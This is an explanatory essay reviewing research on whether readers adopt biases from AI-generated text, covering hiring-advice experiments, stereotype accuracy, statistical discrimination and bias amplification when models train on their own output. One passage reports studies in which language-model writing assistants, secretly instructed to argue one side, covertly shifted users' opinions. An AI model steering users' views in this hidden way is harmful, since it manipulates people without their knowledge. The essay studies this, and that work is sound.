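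The autocomplete study also leaves out most of what makes generated text look authoritative. Autocomplete suggestions are short phrases without any explanation, and they depend partly on what other people search for. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the explanations raised readers' confidence. Someone who is unmoved by "Men suppress their feelings" in a questionnaire might respond differently to three fluent paragraphs on the same theme. The biased statements also differed from the factual ones in wording and truth as well as in source, so we can't tell whether participants detected bias or simply recognised facts.

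Surveys also find limited trust in AI. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of the Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

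Most people don't claim to treat AI as infallible, but they act less cautiously than this suggests. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66% of those who used AI at work admitted relying on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and Pew's browsing data show that people seldom open a summary's sources. Someone can doubt AI in general and still accept a particular sentence, especially if it matches what they already believe or seems too minor to check. Stereotypes in generated text often have both features, so general scepticism probably protects readers less against them than against obvious factual errors.

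## Do readers adopt the bias in what they read?

A reader can accept a slanted sentence and forget it within minutes. The sentence causes the harm that Campbell and colleagues describe only if it affects what readers believe about a group or how they treat its members. People can also act on a model's output without being convinced by it, which psychologists call compliance. A busy recruiter, for example, might follow a program's recommendation without forming any view of the applicants. An experiment that records decisions while a recommendation is on the screen can't distinguish compliance from a change of belief.

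### Why people might learn bias from a model

The reasons to expect biased text to change readers' beliefs come from psychology. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable, and even young children keep track of who knows what. Human speakers show doubt by pausing, correcting themselves or adding "I think", but generated text usually lacks these signals.

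People also tend to ask a chatbot questions when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to learning. Once they have an answer, their curiosity drops and they give less weight to later evidence. If the answer contained a stereotype, fixing the model later would not undo what readers had already learned from it. Repetition also strengthens belief in a false statement, even one that contradicts what the reader knows. A judge who keeps seeing higher risk scores for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same record might learn to expect more crime from Black people, and keep expecting it after the court stops using the scores.

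Most of this evidence comes from experiments without AI, so in 2023 the argument was largely a prediction about generative models. Researchers have since tested whether people learn a bias from AI and whether they keep it, but have paid less attention to whether unsure readers learn more of it than confident ones.

### Learning a system's errors

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then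 change theirs.

Over the session, the share of these participants' first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61%. They gave each first answer before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned its bias and weren't simply copying it. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such shift.

The classifier's answers were more biased than people's, which explains part of the difference. To find out whether the word "AI" also mattered, Glickman and Sharot misled some participants about where the answers came from. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when it disagreed with the other one.

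| Real source of the answers | Described as AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 33% | 17% |
| Other people | 32% | 11% |

The description of the source affected switching more than the real source did. This supports the idea that people give AI extra authority, although Serrano and colleagues found that mentioning AI did not change agreement with biased statements about men and women. Perhaps people defer to AI when they have little else to base a judgment on. Most people have to guess after a glimpse of 12 faces, but most adults already have opinions about men and women.

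In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. One program overestimated this by 25 points on average. After 30 rounds with it, participants' own estimates had moved about 2 points in the same direction, less than a tenth of the program's bias. In a follow-up with five blocks of rounds, the shift was about 5 points. Participants became more accurate by a similar amount after working with an accurate program, and they noticed its influence more than the biased program's. If people learn from whatever a system shows them, a less biased system could make them less biased.

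Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors once they no longer have its advice. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

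In one experiment, participants who started with the AI misclassified 37% of those samples while they had its advice and 33% after the researchers switched it off. Participants who had not yet used the AI misclassified only 7%. In another experiment, the error rate fell further, from 35% with the AI to 18% without it, but people who never had the AI misclassified only 5%. Participants also carried the error over to new samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells.

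These results fit the prediction that a learned bias persists, but they show it persisting only for the rest of a session. Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term", which their experiments can't show. The results fit less well with the idea that people resist correction once they are sure. Participants who misclassified only 7% of the difficult samples on their own misclassified 37% when the AI joined them, so practice did not visibly protect them. Across both groups in that experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so some of them may have followed its advice without believing it.

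People have no prior feelings about invented tissue samples and are not members of the group being judged. People with firm views about immigrants, for example, might resist a biased system more, or accept it more readily if it confirms those views.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments with writing assistants used real generated text and real opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

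Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in their sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant answered that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Jakesch and colleagues express the shift as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

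*d* = (M₁ − M₂) / SD.

The favourable assistant shifted opinions by *d* = 0.22 and the critical one by *d* = 0.19. With a *d* of 0.2, the average person in one group scores higher than about 58% of the other group. The effect on each person is small, but it could matter if millions of people used the same assistant.

Participants' writing shifted by *d* = 0.5, more than twice as much as their opinions. Some of them presumably accepted sentences they did not agree with, so text that people write with a model exaggerates how far the model has persuaded them. But laziness does not explain the whole shift, since only 11.5% of the sentences came entirely from the assistant, and the writing of people who spent four to six minutes on the task still shifted by *d* = 0.34.

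Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30% considered its suggestions unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those who probably agreed with it. Likewise, readers who already hold a stereotype are less likely to notice it in a text.

The same research group later measured opinions both before and after the writing task. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant based on GPT-3.5 offered arguments in favour. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position the assistant argued for than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words.

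In the second experiment, participants gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again their opinions moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not. The voting rights topic involves a stigmatised group, but participants gave opinions on what the law should allow, not on what those people are like. So neither these experiments nor the one on social media tested beliefs about minority groups.

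In the first experiment, some participants read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing on their own, and their opinions shifted less than those of people who saw the arguments as suggestions while writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an AI stop recalling their own ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones it presents, which may explain the difference. Someone reading a search summary does neither, so results from writing assistants may overstate the effect of reading.

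### Can a warning undo the effect?

If people who have learned something from a model are hard to correct, telling them about its bias should not help much. This held in the second experiment Dolan describes, where neither a warning before the task nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift in opinion. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told people to be careful and "nothing helped".

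Warnings have worked better in other studies. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026, in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic views that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the invented tissue samples again and found that warnings reduced the errors people adopted from the AI. Participants with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

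People can tell that a debate partner is trying to persuade them, and partisans have a reason to discount the other side's sources. In the tissue task, participants could check the advice against the picture. People reading autocomplete suggestions have neither advantage. Stereotypes in a story or a summary are probably more like autocomplete suggestions, since they don't look like an attempt to persuade and readers have nothing to check them against.

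### Experiments on race and gender

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement, using pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Of the pictures it generated of financial managers, 85% showed white men. Participants looked at six faces (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then saw sets of three generated pictures for 1.5 seconds each, and repeated the task.

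Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The share for Black men fell from 6.6% to 5.6%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share for white men fell from 28% to 27%.

Participants saw no recommendation during the second round, so they were not simply following one. Those who shifted may have treated the pictures as information about real financial managers, which is the mistake Campbell and colleagues warn about. But participants knew AI had made the pictures, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The experiment also used images instead of text, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the shift lasted.

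*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* included generated text about a social group. Participants chose traits for men and women, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. Short character descriptions by GPT-3.5 explained the recommendations. Depending on the participants' group, these descriptions reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral.

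Descriptions that reinforced stereotypes made people's choices more stereotypical, and descriptions that challenged them reversed the pattern. The effect was very large, accounting for 60% of the variation not explained by the other effects in the analysis (partial η² = 0.60). An earlier experiment with unexplained recommendations found an effect about as large, so the prose does not seem to have added much. Much of the effect may be compliance, since the choices that shifted were those people made with the AI's help. The experiment tested stereotypes about men and women, not minority groups.

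### Following biased hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested race directly in decisions about job applicants. Their 528 American participants completed 1,526 usable scenarios covering 16 occupations. Half were high-status occupations, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and half low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés, all from men, and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, which other people had rated beforehand. Two of these four were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships, such as a post in a Black student union, signalled race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check, so anyone who took the task seriously had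 to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants did the first scenario without AI. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI marked the candidates it recommended. Its advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For the moderate level, Wilson and colleagues copied the preferences of three real language models, which favoured white candidates about three-quarters of the time. They also used a version with those preferences reversed. At the severe level, the AI recommended candidates from one group only.

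The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate.

| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

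Participants chose the groups at similar rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. They resisted somewhat only when the bias was severe, but still chose the group the bias favoured up to 90% of the time.

The 90% is the share of shortlists on which that group had the majority, not its share of the interviews. If nine shortlists in ten have two white candidates and one non-white candidate, and the tenth has the reverse, white candidates get 19 of the 30 interviews, or 63%. With moderate bias, they get about 58%. These are still large disadvantages for equally qualified applicants, but the design prevented larger ones.

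### Compliance without belief

After the task, participants rated the quality of the AI's recommendations and how important they had been to their decisions. Some who rated the quality as poor had followed the recommendations anyway. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI.

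A biased recommendation can change who gets an interview even if the person deciding has a low opinion of it. Text from a model can therefore perpetuate discrimination even when readers don't take it for objective truth. This also weakens the common safeguard of having a person review a model's recommendations before anyone acts on them, because the reviewer might doubt the model and still pass on its bias.

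Participants who rated the advice unimportant, however, largely resisted severe bias that followed common stereotypes, such as recommending only white candidates for high-status jobs. It changed their choices by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 points when the bias went against stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar discrimination more easily. Some participants may also have welcomed advice that favoured groups who usually lose out.

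This analysis was exploratory, meaning that Wilson and colleagues were looking for patterns to test later. Participants also rated the advice only once, after seeing neutral, moderate and severe versions of it, so someone who answered "poor" may have been thinking of just one version. The result is good evidence that people can follow advice they don't trust, but it doesn't show how common this is.

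The main results have a different weakness. With four similar candidates and a rule that forced an uneven choice, participants needed some way to break the tie. The AI provided one, and it looked competent because it never recommended the unqualified candidate. Following it cost participants nothing, and no real applicant lost a job. A recruiter who had to pass over a clearly stronger applicant might follow biased advice less often. (Half of the participants also took a test of their associations between race and status before choosing, which made their choices less stereotypical.)

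Wilson and colleagues describe earlier research on whether people reduce or increase an AI's bias as inconsistent. They cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations they noticed were biased.

The simulated AI produced yes-or-no recommendations, not prose. A written assessment might have more influence because it gives reasons, or less because readers can find fault with them.

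### From experiments to real decisions

None of these experiments shows that generated text changed a real decision about a real person. Most participants came from online panels, and the rest were mainly students. Usually only minutes passed between the AI's output and the final measurement. The biases were also often extreme. One assistant argued one side in 86% of its complete sentences, whereas the stereotypes in current models' stories may become visible only across thousands of samples. For these reasons, the experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary use.

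Other features of these experiments could make them underestimate how much readers adopt bias. A recruiter or social worker may use the same system every day for years, and the bias Glickman and Sharot's participants learned grew with practice. Professionals also have deadlines, although they have expertise and legal duties that online participants lack. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people with some hiring experience did not follow the biased advice noticeably less than others, but few of the online participants were probably professional recruiters.

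Some evidence comes from a case study by Kwong and co-authors, cited by Vicente and Matute (2026), in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. So professionals can learn from a system they work with, as the laboratory results suggest. But the clinicians saw predictions rather than generated prose, and the change was not a bias against a social group.

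To measure how much generated text perpetuates discrimination, researchers would need to follow decisions about interviews, loans or hours of care in places that start using it. Wilson and colleagues call for observational studies of experienced recruiters. A useful study would compare similar applicants before and after the text is introduced, or vary which staff see it. Researchers would also need to ask staff what they believe about the groups concerned, because they could not tell from a falling interview rate alone whether staff had adopted a stereotype or merely followed a recommendation.

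## Can a generated sentence be discriminatory if the statistic behind it is true?

Some differences between groups are real, and a model that hides them misinforms its readers. Wang and colleagues report that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Silence about a difference can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Black people are overrepresented in American prisons, and Gardiner argues in the philosophical essay *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* that justice requires people to acknowledge this, including what it means for one person's chances of going to prison. It seems odd to call generated text discriminatory if it reports such differences correctly.

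This objection applies only to statistics that are true. Researchers often can't check whether a stereotype is true because there is no agreed measure of traits such as warmth or competence, though age is an exception.

### An age gap that census data don't show

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared the apparent ages of men and women online with the actual ages of men and women at work. American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, and occupations with more women do not have younger workers. Yet women looked younger than men in a collection of almost 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google's image search, YouTube, the film database IMDb and other sites. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as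 older.

Guilbeault and colleagues measured how closely language models associated 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", with men or women and with youth or older age. In GPT-2 Large, the more a category was associated with men, the more it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other models, including GPT-4, showed the same pattern, though most of the models are old.

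Some of the images were individually accurate. Female celebrities on IMDb were, on average, 6.5 years younger than male ones when the photographs were taken. The images mislead when someone treats celebrities as a guide to working people in general, much as reporting bias distorts text even if every report is true. The comparison with the census is rough, because the census reports age and sex together only for five broad industries, so it can't rule out age gaps within particular occupations.

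In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and suggested age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored higher than young men. The effect of age was small, at about 0.04 points per year in one analysis, so being 1.6 years younger would lower an applicant's score by less than a tenth of a point. That could still matter if an employer ranks hundreds of similar applicants. GPT-4o mini is no longer a current model, and the study doesn't show whether newer models behave the same way.

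Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such images affect beliefs. They had 459 Americans search Google for pictures of either occupations or, in the control group, unrelated things such as apples, and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and those who picked a man, 0.64 years higher. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so the gap may partly reflect what they already believed.

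The objection offers no defence of these résumés. They imply something about working women that, as far as anyone can check, is false.

### Rates, generalisations and individuals

Suppose the statistic is true. In an invented example, 12% of borrowers in group A default on their loans, compared with 6% in group B. A model could turn these figures into three quite different sentences.

"Members of A default twice as often as members of B" is accurate. "Members of A don't repay their loans" is a generalisation, and 88% of them do repay. "This applicant belongs to A and will default" is a judgement about one person, and a lender who applied it to every applicant from A would be wrong 88% of the time.

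The groups' default rates are little help even in comparing two individuals. If a lender picks one borrower at random from each group, the two behave the same way in 83% of cases, usually because both repay. In 11% of cases only the borrower from A defaults, and in 5% only the borrower from B does. The rates could still help a bank forecast its total losses, because that doesn't require knowing which borrowers will default.

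Linguists call a sentence like "Xs are Y" a *generic*. It doesn't specify how many Xs are Y, and people don't judge it by counting. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian give the example of "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people accept although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. People reject "Books are paperbacks", although most books are.

Generics can mislead because people accept them on weak evidence but interpret them strongly. In experiments that Bian and Cimpian describe, most participants who read an unfamiliar generic assumed it held for more than 90% of the category. People also tend to attribute the trait to the group's nature rather than to circumstances. If a model writes "Members of A are bad with money", a trusting reader might therefore infer that the rate is far higher than 12% and that the cause is inborn.

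*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) notes that, in experiments with invented animals, people accepted generics such as "Morseths have silver fur" even when only about 10% of the animals had the trait. Little was known about whether people treat generics about social groups the same way.

### Are stereotypes usually accurate?

The psychologist Lee Jussim makes the strongest empirical case for the accuracy of stereotypes in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Jussim counts more than 50 studies of stereotype accuracy. In a typical one, students estimate the graduation rates of several ethnic groups, and researchers compare the estimates with census figures. When researchers average the estimates across participants, the correlation with the true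 figures is nearly always above 0.5, as are about half of the correlations for individual participants. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large.

Jussim doesn't claim that every stereotype is accurate. Beliefs about national character often don't match the results of personality tests, and people generally exaggerate the differences between political parties. Any belief that all members of a group share a trait is almost certainly false.

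A high correlation between people's guesses and the true rates shows that people know which groups have higher rates, but not that they know by how much. Suppose the true rates for three groups are 10%, 20% and 30%, and someone guesses 20%, 50% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, although the guesses triple the gaps between groups. To detect this exaggeration, researchers also need to measure how far each guess is from the true rate.

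Bian and Cimpian object that these studies test the wrong kind of belief, because someone can know the statistics about a group and still think in generics. They cite research in which people's agreement with a generic predicted their expectations about an unfamiliar individual better than their estimate of the rate did. Jussim replies that nobody has shown that most stereotypes are generics, or that people who agree with a generic take it to mean "all". For example, people who agree that Alaska is cold don't think every day there is freezing.

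Jussim's reply is reasonable for groups that people know well. Someone who has lived in Alaska can interpret "Alaska is cold" correctly. A reader who learns about an unfamiliar minority from a chatbot has no such knowledge to help them interpret a generated sentence. The studies also measured what people believe, so they don't show that a model's stereotypes are accurate.

The two sides also disagree about how people judge individuals. Jussim argues that people rely on stereotypes mainly when they know little about a person, and that clear, relevant information about the person largely replaces them. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* challenges this with experiments on 5,138 people. Participants used group differences to judge individuals when those differences should no longer have mattered. This happened with gender, race, nationality and age,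 and the pattern differed from the one found in similar judgements that didn't involve social groups. A reader who gets a true group rate from a chatbot may therefore misapply it to a person even when better information about that person is available.

### How a true rate can perpetuate discrimination

Economists use the term *statistical discrimination* for using a visible trait, such as race or sex, as a proxy for something that can't be observed, such as skill. It requires no hostility. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) trace the idea to two papers from the 1970s, one by Edmund Phelps and one by Kenneth Arrow.

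In Phelps's model, an employer sees a worker's test score θ, which is an imperfect measure of the worker's skill *q*. The best estimate of that skill is a weighted average of the score and the average skill μ of the worker's group:

E(*q* | θ) = *w*θ + (1 − *w*)μ, where *w* = σ² / (σ² + σ_ε²).

Here σ² is the variance of skill within the group, and σ_ε² is the variance of the test's errors. Suppose two applicants both score 80, but one comes from a group that averages 70 and the other from a group that averages 60. If *w* is 0.5, the employer rates them at 75 and 70. If a better test raises *w* to 0.9, the ratings are 79 and 78. The group average matters less as information about the individual improves, so an employer who can easily learn more about applicants has little reason to use the average.

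The model takes the difference between the groups as given, but later research showed how discrimination can create one. Suppose two groups start with equal ability, but employers' tests are less precise for one of them, perhaps because of a language barrier. Employers then give less weight to those workers' scores, so the workers gain less from improving their skills. In a version of the model by Lundberg and Startz, investment in skills is proportional to this weight, *w*, so a group with half the *w* invests half as much and ends up less skilled on average.

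In Arrow's model, the groups can start out identical in every respect. If employers expect few members of a group to have the skills for a job, members of that group gain less from acquiring those skills, so fewer do. The employers' belief becomes true because they held it, and an employer who checked the figures would find it accurate. Economists call such a belief a *self-fulfilling stereotype*.

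These models are theoretical and don't measure how much real inequality arises this way, but they show that a true sentence can still help perpetuate discrimination. If a chatbot correctly tells employers that members of a group are less likely to have a certain skill, and employers then interview fewer of them, the group's next generation has less reason to learn that skill.

Equal treatment can carry past discrimination forward. If a school gives girls lower marks than boys for equally good work, girls lose places even at a university that applies the same entry requirements to everyone. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes this *systemic* discrimination, which accumulates over several stages, from *direct* discrimination at a single stage. A generated summary of the students' records could report every mark correctly and still pass on the school's bias.

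Economists have paid much less attention to employers whose beliefs are wrong. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues reviewed empirical research on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs. Researchers who overlook this possibility can mistake false beliefs for prejudice, or for a rational response to real differences. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs saw the concept of statistical discrimination itself as an example of racism creeping into economic theory.

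### Can a belief wrong someone if the evidence supports it?

Philosophers disagree about whether a true statistic can justify a belief about a person. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less than white diners on average. When a Black diner sits down, Spencer expects a poor tip. Spencer has no ill will and has not distorted the evidence.

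Common explanations of racism don't easily account for this case. Spencer's belief isn't racist if racist beliefs must be false or hateful, and Spencer does nothing wrong if only actions can wrong people, since the diner gets the same service as everyone else. Basu concludes that people can wrong others simply by what they believe about them. An unjust society produces evidence for demeaning beliefs, so a belief that follows the evidence can still wrong someone. But the puzzle arises only if readers accept Basu's assumption that Spencer wrongs the diner.

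A related view, *moral encroachment*, holds that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified, so a belief that could wrong someone needs more evidence. Gardiner discusses a real case from the Cosmos Club in Washington, where nearly all the attendants were Black and few of the members were. A white woman took the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Defenders of moral encroachment argue that the statistics were not enough to justify her belief, because such mistakes add to a long history of humiliation.

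Gardiner rejects moral encroachment but agrees that such beliefs are unjustified. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, the evidence supports "a yellow bird probably died", but not "a yellow bird died". Spencer's evidence likewise supports, at most, the belief that this diner will probably tip badly. Believing it outright is an ordinary error of reasoning, whatever the moral stakes. Franklin's case also had better evidence than the statistics, since every attendant wore a uniform.

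Even a claim hedged with "probably" can be wrong, because a difference between averages doesn't show what most members of a group do. Suppose the average tip in Spencer's restaurant is 17%, and that 60% of Black diners tip 18% while the rest tip 10%. Black diners then tip 14.8% on average, which is below the restaurant's average, yet any one of them will probably tip more than 17%.

Moral encroachment also has some strange implications. Gardiner points out that it allows the belief that a randomly chosen person probably has brown eyes, but may forbid the same belief about a random prisoner. The belief about the prisoner has stronger support, because brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, but it is morally riskier. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* adds that for some racial generalisations, high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify.

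The dispute makes little practical difference when a generated sentence states something about a real person purely because of their group. Basu would object to the wrong done to the person, and Gardiner to the missing evidence. They disagree more about hedged sentences, such as "this customer is probably a poor tipper". Some defenders of moral encroachment think that these can wrong people too, because they still pigeonhole someone. Gardiner would allow them where the evidence supports the "probably". That would permit many risk scores and screening reports, if the statistics behind them were good enough.

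### Do models recognise real differences?

If both hiding and misusing group differences can do harm, a good model has to tell when a difference matters. Most fairness tests don't measure this. Of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 counted any difference between groups as a fault, so a model that ignored group membership could get a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets are about facts, including American law. One question asks which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule could forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

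The other four sets depend on values. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans or white Americans into an occupation, and counts "Black Americans" as correct if they are underrepresented there. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject that answer even if they knew all the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may dispute these values, and advise against averaging the scores from different sets.

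They use two measures. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions with a real difference on which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions with a real difference, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 questions where it should treat the groups alike. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing scores a third on both.

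The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were less likely to invent differences (contextual awareness) but no more likely to recognise real ones (difference awareness).

Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognising differences between groups. Wang and colleagues added four published instructions of this kind to the prompts of three larger models. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which of two religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum, perhaps because the instruction made models less willing to deny asylum to both groups.

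Models instructed to pay more attention to group differences recognised more of the real ones but also distinguished between groups when they shouldn't have. A single instruction is therefore unlikely to make models distinguish between groups only when the difference matters.

These results come from models that are two years old, and half of the question sets explicitly concern the United States. As with BBQ, multiple-choice answers may also poorly predict what a model writes in stories or letters of recommendation.

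## Does bias grow when models are trained on generated text?

A self-fulfilling stereotype lasts because people act on it, but generated text could sustain a stereotype without this, by becoming training text for later models. If each model slightly exaggerates a pattern and the next one learns the exaggerated version, a small distortion could grow large.

### The loop in numbers

People publish text that a model has written. A developer later collects it along with human writing and trains a new model on the mixture. That model writes more text, and the cycle repeats.

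Suppose again that "he" follows "the engineer said that" in 70% of cases and "she" in the rest. In this invented example, each model learns its training text perfectly and writes at a temperature of 0.9, and the next model trains only on that output. The first model writes "he" 72% of the time and the second 74%. Over many rounds it is easier to work with the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because each round simply divides them by the temperature *T*. After *n* rounds,

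ln[*p*_n / (1 − *p*_n)] = ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] / *T*ⁿ.

At a temperature of 0.9, each round of training divides the log-odds by 0.9. A share of 70% (log-odds of 0.85) therefore grows to 81% (log-odds of 1.43) after five rounds and 92% after ten, and it keeps approaching 100%. At a temperature of 1 the share would stay at 70% on average, and at higher temperatures it would drift towards 50%.

Small groups lose a much larger fraction of their share. If 1% of the characters a model writes about belong to a minority, the same five rounds reduce that share to 0.04%.

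If half of the training text in every round is the original human writing, the share of "he" in the training text settles at about 72%. At that point, the share is 70% in the human half and 74% in the generated half, and a model trained on this mix again writes "he" 74% of the time. The minority's share of the training text settles at 0.7% instead of vanishing.

| Generated share of each round's training text | Long-run share of "he" in the training text |
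|---|---|
| 10% | 70.2% |
| 35% | 71.1% |
| 50% | 72.1% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% |

In this example, a moderate amount of generated text has little effect, and the pattern keeps growing only when human text is scarce. But temperature has a weak effect, and preference tuning can change a pattern much more, in either direction. Zheng and colleagues found that nearly all the chief executives invented by some current models are women, and models trained on their text could learn that pattern too.

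### Runaway feedback and model collapse

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a general condition for the loop to stay under control. Suppose that each round adds *m* new examples from people and *k* from the latest model, and that a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. However many rounds follow, the bias then grows by at most

((*m* + *k*) / *m*) · δ.

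In the engineer example, δ is 2.4 percentage points, the most that a temperature of 0.9 can add in one round. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the limit is 4.7 points, and the generated text settled about 4 points above the original 70%. Without any new human text, *m* is zero and there is no limit.

The limit still allows substantial bias if δ is large. Taori and Hashimoto tested a program that labels people in pictures of activities where about 70% of the people were women. The first version already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when half of the new labels came from human annotators and 97% when a fifth did.

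Their experiment with text had a better result, with no increase in toxicity. They had GPT-2 complete sentences, some of them toxic, for 13 rounds in which 80% of the new text was generated. With nucleus sampling, 14.5% of the completions were toxic both at the start and at the end. With beam search, which looks for the most likely text instead of sampling at random, toxicity fell by about 3 points, but the text became much more repetitive. Random sampling preserves the proportions a model has learned, so repeated training is less likely to amplify bias.

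*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes an experiment with pictures of celebrities' faces in which repeated training on models' output made the minority group disappear completely and reduced accuracy by 15%. The experiment used image models, so it doesn't show what would happen with text.

The disappearance is an extreme case of *model collapse*, the loss of rare content and quality that Shumailov and co-authors described in 2023. Chance alone can make a word disappear, even at a temperature of 1. If a word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each of 1,000 samples, it has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. A model trained only on samples that lack the word cannot recover it.

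Gerstgrasser and co-authors replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf found in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) that fresh data slowed but did not stop the loss of diversity in their experiments with logical expressions. The two findings are compatible because supplying new data differs from keeping all the old data.

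### Does human text also stop bias from growing?

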